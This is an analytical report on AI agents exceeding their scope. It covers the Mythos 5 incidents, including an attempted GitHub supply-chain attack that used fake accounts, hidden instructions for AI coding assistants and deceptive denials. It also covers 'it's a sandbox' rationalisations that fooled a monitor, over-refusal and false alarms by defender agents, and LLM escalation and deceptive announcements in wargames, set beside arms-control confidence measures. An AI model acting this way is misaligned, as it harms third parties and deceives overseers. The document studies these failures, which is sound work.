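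Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the other version more usable, so it released that one. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

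During training, Mythos 5 had also justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the website or application was fake, in about 0.025% of episodes. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card on the reasoning that this was "a sandbox anyway", which was true. This behavior became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

This kind of excuse can also mislead whoever is checking on the agent. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems reads a model's actions and reasoning after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation. When the researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about half.

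### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, staff at AISI noticed data leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been testing seven models on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations or otherwise gone beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

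In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its exercise. It found a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the task and tried to get malicious code added to the project. It created fake accounts to vouch for the code, emailed the maintainers under invented names and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a supposedly independent defence, which it planned to time a few minutes after the denial. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

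AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and its list of causes does not include a false claim that they were offline. The set-up faults it does list include the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone and, in a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt that led the agent to think it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But Mythos 5 also exceeded its scope in some runs where it had everything it needed. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had turned off the models' hacking filters and put no limits on their network access.

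AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. The deception doesn't settle the question, because an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise would also have hidden its intentions from him, since a realistic exercise rewards stealth.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in experiments at AISI, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, software periodically replaces the agent's record with a shorter summary that the agent then works from. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer and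 the scope.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every replay, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, clearly contradicted themselves.

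Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for their conclusions about the maintainer. Mythos 5 used them most. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This suggests bias but doesn't establish it, because the maintainer was real, and it is usually easier to find bad arguments for a false conclusion than for a true one. A stronger test would include simulated maintainers, to see whether the models ever argued badly that a maintainer was real.

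Newer models again did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or a better ability to recognise a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

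So far the detailed evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents, and AISI is giving METR its own incident records. METR published a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but based it only on that risk report, without investigating the incidents.

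### Error, motivated reasoning or indifference?

An agent might attack a real system because it has made an honest mistake, for instance after someone told the agent it was offline. It might instead have convinced itself that the system was simulated because that belief would let it finish the task. Or it might not care much whether the target is real, in which case its remarks about simulations have little to do with what it does. These explanations predict different experimental results.

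| Experiment | Honest error | Motivated reasoning | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add signs that the target is real | The agent changes its mind and stops | It explains the signs away | It may change its mind but carries on |
| State plainly that the target is real | It stops | It stops or looks for another excuse | It carries on |
| Show a fresh copy the same evidence | The copy agrees, if it has the same briefing | The copy more often says "real" | No clear prediction |
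| Offer a way to quit | It has little reason to quit | It may quit, since it no longer needs the excuse | It quits only if the task is not worth finishing |

Motivated reasoning fits Mythos 5's behavior better than honest error does. Honest error can explain why Mythos 5 first believed it was in a simulation, but not why it became more confident as the evidence against this grew, or why its willingness to admit harm varied with who would read the answer. It also did similar things at AISI, where it had not been told that it was offline.

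But motivated reasoning alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 went ahead just as often after acknowledging that the target might be real. That looks like partial indifference to a risk of harm, though a plain statement that the machine was real did stop it from publishing the package there. By the reasoning in the second section, it should have stopped when the chance that the target was real reached about 0.1%, but its actual threshold seems to have been closer to 100%.

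AISI's result is harder to reconcile with this, because Mythos 5 kept attacking after reading that the maintainer was a real person. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the last thing the model read before acting, while AISI put the facts in a long summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns. The scope reminders lost much of their effect within three turns, so the facts in the summary may have lost influence in the same way.

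That suggests Mythos 5 may have explained the evidence away without having a motive to do so. A language model continues the text in front of it, and if that text shows an agent attacking a simulated company for a thousand actions, the most natural continuation is more of the same. But Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 read the same text and always held back, so something about Mythos 5 must also have made it more likely to continue the attack.

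The evidence for motivated reasoning is clearest for the internal research model. It questioned whether the internet was real, ran tests, and then misread the results in a way that let it continue. When Anthropic replayed this period with unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for simulated ones. Indifference is a poor explanation for its behavior, because it stopped when the researchers made it start from the fact that the company was real, and it quit when it could. In later questioning, it always admitted at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it switched to concluding that the internet was real.

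Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but wrongly believed it had permission to attack. More proof that the company existed made no difference, while signs that the model lacked permission mostly stopped it. This is close to an honest error about scope, but it was careless because Opus 4.7, when asked what the system was, put the chance that it belonged to an unrelated company at 25% on average, yet almost never tried to find out. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

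The early Opus 4.6 looks most like a model that made an honest mistake in a badly built exercise. It never called its surroundings simulated. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to someone else in only about 1%. But Anthropic has not replayed this incident with altered evidence, as it did with the others, so nobody knows whether a clear sign that the machine belonged to someone else would have stopped it.

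## Could one agent's false alarm grow into a conflict?

If Hugging Face had struck back at the machines attacking it, it would have hit bystanders, and some of those bystanders may run defender agents too. A false alarm can grow into a conflict if the response to it alarms somebody else, who then responds in a way that alarms others. Such a chain behaves like an infection. Suppose that five outsiders notice each response that reaches beyond an agent's own network, that half of them take it for an attack, and that one in ten of those responds beyond its own network as well. Each response then leads on average to

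5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

further ones, and the chain soon dies out. If half of the alarmed parties responded that way, the figure would be 1.25 and the chain would tend to grow.

Hugging Face's real response did not lead to this kind of escalation, because the company did not strike back. Researchers have some evidence on how often agents mistake harmless things for attacks and on how models retaliate in games, but nobody seems to have measured the whole chain from false alarm to conflict.

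### Do AI agents raise false alarms?

Language models have escalated false alarms in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had them run a simulated vending machine business that started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine before the goods had arrived, concluded that the business was failing and declared it closed. When the fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery once, too early, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It threatened legal action every day, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

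Both models could have solved the problem by waiting and checking again. Instead, they based each wrong conclusion on the last, so the alarm grew even though no opponent had done anything. These are old models, though, and each was run only five times. Sonnet also made more money on average than the one person who tried the task.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real email accounts and control of their own machines, then let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password in confidence, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with her approval it wiped its whole local email setup, but the message stayed on the provider's server. Ash had overreacted but stolen nothing, yet an agent outside the laboratory later put it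 on a public "arrests" list for stealing credentials.

After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported an invented emergency about a dangerous man. Ash emailed a warning to all its contacts. Within minutes, several people who received it asked the researcher what was going on. If the recipients had been agents as trusting as Ash, they might have passed the warning on.

Ash also took part in an attack that was labelled a test. It had agreed to follow the rules in a shared document, and a researcher who was not its owner added an "Agents' Security Test Day" to the document, on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down.

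The agents also got a good deal right. One decoded instructions hidden in a fake system update, which told other agents to spread a false report of a data wipe, and refused to publish the update. It refused again when the instructions came in a picture. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their findings don't show how often agents overreact.

Studies of defender agents come closer to giving a rate, but their results differ. The models in Barnes's *OpenSec* simulations acted against something innocent in about half to four fifths of episodes. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found mostly the opposite mistake. They replayed four days of network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or passing it to a human analyst.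 All the agents used GPT-4.1, but they organised the investigation in five different ways.

All five approaches missed at least 40% of the 225 alerts that came from attacks. They raised far fewer false alarms, and all five correctly dismissed 879 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. When an agent's searches found nothing, it usually dismissed the alert, as if finding no evidence proved the alert was harmless. One approach made the agent review its own decisions, which increased its false alarms from 8 to 65, and most of its reversals involved no new evidence. Tsegai and colleagues did much better with a system in which a separate agent challenged each decision and another judged the dispute. It missed only 3.1% of attacks and, by their figures, raised about a dozen false alarms.

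Much of the difference from *OpenSec* probably comes from the tasks. Barnes's models faced an attack in every episode and could isolate machines themselves. The agents in the alert study mostly saw routine events, such as successful email logins, and could only call a human.

Other measurements vary just as widely:

- In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 80 harmless alerts it saw, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 73.
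- In *BlueSTAR*, a small model that read raw logs during an attack chose the right action 18 times out of 469. In 313 cases it chose to isolate its own machine. With filtered evidence, it was right all four times it acted.
- *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 43.8% of defenders' requests for help with securing a system. Saying that the work was authorised may have made refusals more likely.
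- In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), agents chose chess moves together after the researchers had told them to be suspicious. In one game without an imposter, three honest agents accused three different colleagues. In another, an agent noticed its own bad reasoning and concluded that it must be the imposter.

GPT-5 could still raise false alarms despite its perfect score on 80 harmless alerts. An agent that raised a false alarm on 3% of harmless alerts would have about a 9% chance of getting 80 in a row right. Tsegai and colleagues say a large security team handles tens of thousands of alerts a day, so even a 1% rate would mean hundreds of false alarms daily. Most would do no harm if the agent only called an analyst.

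Agents therefore do raise false alarms, but the rate varies too much with the model, the evidence and the instructions for a single figure to be useful. None of these studies measured how often an agent mistakes an authorised test for an attack, which is the rate that would matter most here.

### The fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two parties who both want peace can end up fighting. In his example, a man hears a noise downstairs, takes his gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may fear that the man is about to shoot. Knowing this, the man may want to shoot first, and the burglar can work that out too. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*.

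Suppose that two companies' agents can each disable the other, and that whoever strikes first suffers much less. Neither company wants a fight. Suppose also that 5% of such agents strike because of a false alarm. Another 10% strike if they think the chance of being struck is at least 5%, another 15% if they think it is at least 15%, another 30% if they think it is at least 30%, and the remaining 40% if they think it is at least 60%. Each agent knows these proportions but not which kind of agent it faces.

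| Step in the reasoning | Chance that the other agent strikes |
|---|---|
| Some agents raise false alarms | 5% |
| Agents that will not accept a 5% risk also strike | 15% |
| Agents that will not accept a 15% risk join them | 30% |
| Agents that will not accept a 30% risk join them | 60% |
| Agents that will not accept a 60% risk join them | 100% |

The chance in this table rises only because the agents think about what the others will think, not because any of them has become more hostile or received new evidence. But a small change stops the process. If the agents that strike at a 5% risk instead tolerated any risk below 6%, the chance would stay at 5%. Fear of this kind may therefore have no effect for years and then grow quickly when the false alarm rate rises slightly.

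The argument applies only when striking first gives an advantage. Bombers on airfields gave both sides that advantage in the Cold War. A company that can isolate its own machines usually gains little by disabling someone else's, so its agent has little reason to strike first even if it expects trouble. The agents must also reason about one another's fears. Software that follows a fixed playbook doesn't do that, although it can still retaliate.

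### Retaliation when moves go wrong

Game theorists study retaliation with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who uses *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, in which players always saw each other's moves correctly.

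Suppose each move has a small chance of coming out wrong. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one of them defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first player then retaliates in turn, and they take turns defecting until another mistake happens. That mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting in every round.

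Over a long game, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible situations, so each of them cooperates only half the time. Their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. The chance that a player cooperates n rounds after the start is

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

which comes to 68% after 50 rounds and 57% after 100 if one move in a hundred goes wrong. A lower error rate delays the decline but does not prevent it. The same thing happens if the moves are correct and the players sometimes misread them. For a defender agent, that would be a false alarm.

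The players can avoid this by sometimes forgiving a defection. *Generous tit-for-tat* cooperates after a defection with some probability g. Too much generosity invites abuse. A player who defects once against a generous partner gains 2, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the partner retaliates, the defector loses 3 in the next round, and this happens with probability 1 − g. Defecting brings no profit as long as

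3(1 − g) ≥ 2

so g can be at most one third. Someone who defects in every round gets 1 + 4g on average, which is more than 3 only if g is above one half, so the limit of one third is the one that counts. Molander derived the general rule in 1985. In computer simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, strict tit-for-tat spread first and then gave way to generous players who forgave about a third of defections. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two such players still cooperate about 97% of the time.

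Wu and Axelrod (1995) added errors to an old tournament and compared generosity with *contrition*, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without answering it. Generosity did very well against players who had not adapted to errors, but contrition did even better among players who had, and it was harder to exploit. However, a player can be contrite only if it knows it made a mistake, and a defender agent that has just raised a false alarm believes it is answering an attack.

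A more serious problem with forgiveness in network security is that an intruder can pass off a probe as an accident. The limit of one third holds for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a single theft gained the intruder 10 instead of 2, and retaliation still took away 3, even certain retaliation would not deter it. A defender can therefore risk forgiving someone who scans its servers, but not someone who copies its customer database. Retaliation in later rounds also won't deter an intruder who never comes back.

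Language models did at least as well in these games as the best of 240 classical strategies, according to *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025). But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimates that in 7% to 21% of rounds, models departed from the simple strategy they most resembled. If all these departures were errors, two players who forgave a third of defections would cooperate in about 83% of rounds at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. Some of the departures were probably deliberate, so real errors may be rarer.

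Models also seem to forgive too little when they cannot talk. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), models with a neutral persona retaliated harshly when they could not communicate. After both players had defected, these models returned to cooperation with a probability of only 0.09, compared with 0.22 when they could exchange messages. Another persona defected almost all the time whether or not it could talk, as cheap talk theory predicts. The researchers conclude that a cooperative agent can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from exploitation.

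### What models do in simulated wars

A prisoner's dilemma has two moves, neither much worse than the other, whereas each side in a war can also choose how far to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight invented countries. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. The models are long out of date, but the study prompted much of the later work.

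Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear power in a crisis. It played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model predicted its rival's next move, announced its own intended move and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

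The actions matched the announcements about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% for Gemini. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear weapons came in, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that had learned to trust Claude during the quiet turns was therefore likely to misjudge it when a mistake would do the most harm.

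Payne also built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the software replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was informed of the accident, and its rival saw only the escalation. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. This is close to the situation after a false alarm, except that in the game the side at fault knows about its mistake and could try to correct it.

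Some of the models instead looked for an advantage in their accidents. One reasoned that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini concluded that an accident had probably made it look more reckless to its rival than it was, and planned to exploit that impression. Claude once raised the opposite concern, that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. A rival in such a game would therefore be unwise to believe that an escalation was accidental, even when it was.

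All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out war. (A few of the paper's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own decisions, but its main text attributes them to the accidents.) Both times, GPT-5.2 was close enough to the top of the scale that a single accident was enough to reach it, whereas an accident at the level of a diplomatic protest would have started much further away.

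The models rarely backed down. After an action at the nuclear level, the rival chose something milder only 25% of the time. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all actions.

### How much do these games say about real agents?

The games gave the models good reasons to fight. Every game ended with a winner, some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable. Accidents could only escalate the conflict, because the software never replaced an attack with something milder. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the deadlines may not explain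 the whole difference, but the result still shows that a model's caution can depend heavily on the scenario.

The models may also have escalated because they recognised that they were in a game and nobody could get hurt. If so, they might escalate less in a real crisis.

Comparisons with people do not settle whether today's models are more aggressive than humans. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders risked losing their cities. People playing a wargame would be a fairer comparison, but Payne's tournament had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. That study used models from 2024, so its results are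 weak evidence about the models companies use now.

The agents differ even more in what they can do. Payne's models could choose from a long list of ways to hurt their rival. *BlueSTAR* acts only inside its own network, so it could raise many false alarms without attacking anyone. It might still cause an outage that outsiders misread, as may have happened in Syria in 2012, but an outage gives another company's agent much less reason to respond than an intrusion does. In the calculation at the start of this section, the share of alarmed parties that respond beyond their own networks would be close to zero. The wargames are therefore better evidence about agents that have permission to strike back than about the defender agents that companies run today.

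### What could make machines more dangerous than people

Speed is the most obvious concern. *BlueSTAR* cites security industry figures showing that an intruder takes an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds, so defenders have good reason to automate their responses. The American false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 32 minutes. Two agents that each took 128 seconds to respond, like Microsoft's software in the QNET case, could make 15 moves between them in that time.

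*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which human experts played countries whose forces included many autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed how much freedom their systems had in order to show resolve, so governments in a crisis might give machines more freedom just when mistakes are most dangerous. Because the machines were imaginary, the game shows only what experts think such systems would do, which is weaker evidence than watching real ones.

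Shared errors could also turn a small mistake into a large one. Suppose two agents each misread ambiguous events of a certain kind 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both misread the same event 1% of the time. That rises to about 7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.68, as they did for copies of one model in the forecasting experiment described earlier. Now suppose a thousand companies run agents that each have a 1% chance of misreading a harmless software update. Independent errors would produce about ten false alarms. Perfectly shared errors would usually produce none, but about one update in a hundred would set off a thousand false alarms at once, which would look much like a coordinated attack.

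Nobody has shown that defender agents running on the same model tend to make the same errors, though there is a hint of this in Tsegai and colleagues' results. Their five approaches all ran on GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 of 225 attacks. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed only about nine in common. Some attacks may have been harder to recognise, which would also explain some of the overlap. At least one approach caught each of the other 199 attacks, so the way an agent investigates also matters a great deal.

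Shapira and colleagues observed two agents make the same error. The agents ran on the same Claude model and had the same owner. Both received an email falsely claiming that somebody had stolen the owner's accounts, and both rejected it. But they checked the claim by asking the account that the thief would have controlled, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. One of them called this "good redundancy". If the theft had been real, both would have missed it for the same reason.

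Agents that talk to each other can also spread suspicion. In the same study, a researcher asked these two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they later read each other's summaries, the first warned the second that the researcher was trying to manipulate them, and they agreed to be more careful. She was testing them and meant no harm, so the warning was a false alarm, though a useful one. A malicious agent could exploit such exchanges. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which one persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. It also warns that agents can't tell poor coordination from hostility when nobody can vouch for a newcomer.

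People have often stopped an escalation by waiting for better evidence, as Perroots advised in 1983. Agents that respond to each other automatically leave little time for that, but slowing them down may not be enough. Payne's models had time to write about 780,000 words of reasoning, and they often identified the danger in it. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, against a copy of itself, it wrote that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would make it look weak.

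## Which agreements have let rival states hold exercises without causing alarm?

Rival governments can stop alarm from escalating if they agree beforehand what to announce, how to behave when their forces meet and whom to ask for an explanation. Diplomats call these agreements *confidence-building measures*. They are meant to make peaceful intentions easier to see, without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the well-known ones between 1963 and 1990, and several have outlasted the treaties that did limit weapons.

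### A line for asking

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link, the hotline, in 1963. Leaders can use it to ask about a suspected attack or to report an accident involving their own forces. A denial is not reliable evidence, since an attacker would also deny attacking. The hotline is therefore most useful after accidents, when both sides want the truth to be known.

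A second agreement, signed in 1971, requires each side to report any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*). Each side must also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, but only if it judges that they could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States does not seem to have reported the 1979 NORAD alarm to the Soviet Union. U.S. officials may have thought the alarm created no such risk because they had dismissed it so quickly, but Brezhnev clearly thought it did.

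Governments don't always use their hotlines. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues report in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) that India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the missile launch only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was a provocation or a test.

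### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft flew mock attacks on ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes of the aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships must avoid collisions, keep out of each other's formations and not shine lights at each other's bridges. Each side must also give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

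The agreement also bans simulated attacks, which *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* describes as aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The ban prevents false alarms by removing a harmless reason to aim weapons at another ship. If peaceful crews used to aim their guns for practice in one encounter in ten, and the ban cuts that to one in a thousand, captains have to work out what an aimed gun means far less often. But an aimed gun is then a hundred times stronger evidence of an attack, so a crew that carelessly breaks the rule is in more danger than before.

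The rules have gaps. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct. The U.S. Naval Institute describes how Russian aircraft have since flown very close to American ships, leaving captains to guess at their intent. At American insistence, the agreement has no rules for submarines operating against each other. It also applies only on and over the high seas, so it did not cover the US Navy's mock bombing run over Zeleny in April 1983.

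Complaints go through naval attachés and then to a yearly meeting of the two navies. At the start of the first meeting, in 1973, the airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, but the American admiral, John Weinel, falsely told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. People tend to believe a confession that makes the speaker look bad, even a false one, and *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the Soviet admiral went around praising Weinel's honesty.

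The annual review meetings continued when relations soured. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around one of its ships in the Barents Sea, and considered postponing that year's review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow for the review but skipped the lavish entertainment.

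### Did the rules at sea work?

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports the most quoted figure, a fall in U.S.-Soviet naval incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. If incidents happen independently, a yearly count of 100 would normally vary by about ten either way, so the fall is too large to be chance. But relations improved in the same period. The two governments signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms the day after the naval agreement, and the United States was leaving Vietnam, where its large naval presence had given the Soviets something to follow.

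The years when relations were bad are more informative. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the war that followed Egypt's exercise, and had no serious incident. After the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner in 1983, their navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said there were still far fewer incidents than in the 1960s. Better relations can't explain the drop, because relations were bad in the early 1980s.

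Lehman had earlier recalled that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. He said the Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was an interested party, but his recollections describe specific changes on both sides.

The counts are less reliable than they look. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia. It gave the example of a simulated attack from beyond visual range, which a crew might not report because there was nothing to film. An agreement can also change what crews count as an incident. The agreement probably reduced dangerous encounters, but nobody can say how much of the fall from 100 to 40 it caused.

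### One exercise under the Vienna rules

Armies are harder to regulate than ships, because an army that gathers for an exercise is also in a position to invade. In 1975 the European states, the United States and Canada promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 doubled the notice to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It also required the host to invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, lowered these figures to 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers.

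Suppose a country plans an exercise with 14,000 troops, starting on 1 September.

1. By 15 November of the previous year, it lists the exercise in a calendar that it sends to the other participating states.
2. By 21 July it sends them formal notice of the purpose, dates, area, troop numbers and main weapons.
3. Because the exercise has more than 13,000 troops, it also invites each of them to send up to two observers.
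4. During the exercise it briefs the observers and shows them the troops, and they compare what they see with the notice.

If a neighbour is worried by long columns of tanks it photographs in late August, it can check them against the details in the July notice. The notice is credible because an attacker would lose surprise by sending it.

If the neighbour sees something that doesn't fit, such as a second force gathering 200 kilometres away, it can demand an explanation. Under the procedure described in the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), the host has 48 hours to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the neighbour can call a meeting within another 48 hours. It can also request an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 36 hours, though no state has to accept more than three inspections a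 year.

It is hard to tell how much inspections reduced alarm. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier, and such visits became routine. But Gorbachev was also seeking better relations and soon announced large troop cuts, so Europe would probably have grown calmer without inspectors. When inspectors on a routine visit find an ordinary exercise, it is also hard to know what would have happened without them. A harder test came in February 2022, when Ukraine and the Baltic states used the procedure for unusual military activities. It did not stop the invasion, but it drew attention to Russia's absence from the meeting on 16 February.

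### Staying under the threshold

Governments have a reason to keep exercises just below a reporting threshold. Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the 13,000 that requires observers. Several NATO governments thought the real total was many times higher. Both figures could be defensible, because the Vienna Document counts troops who take part in the same activity under a single command. A government that splits 36,000 troops into five exercises of 7,200, each with its own commander, can argue that it does not have to notify other states.

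The document also exempts exercises that come as a surprise to the troops themselves. The host has to announce these only when they begin, and has to invite observers only if they last more than 72 hours. The exemption lets an army test how fast its units can get ready. If it had to tell dozens of governments six weeks ahead, the units would probably hear of it. But an army preparing a surprise attack can use the exemption too, and most of the other Russian manoeuvres in the weeks before the 2022 invasion fell under it.

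Notice rules based on troop counts also miss some of the most alarming exercises. The Vienna rules would probably not have required notice of Able Archer 83, because it was mainly a headquarters exercise. A separate 1989 agreement partly fills this gap by requiring the United States and Russia to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year.

### Notices of missile launches

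The 1971 agreement required notice only of missiles that would leave a country's territory toward the other side. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, signed in 1988, covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. At least 24 hours ahead, the launching side must give the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short postponement needs no new message.

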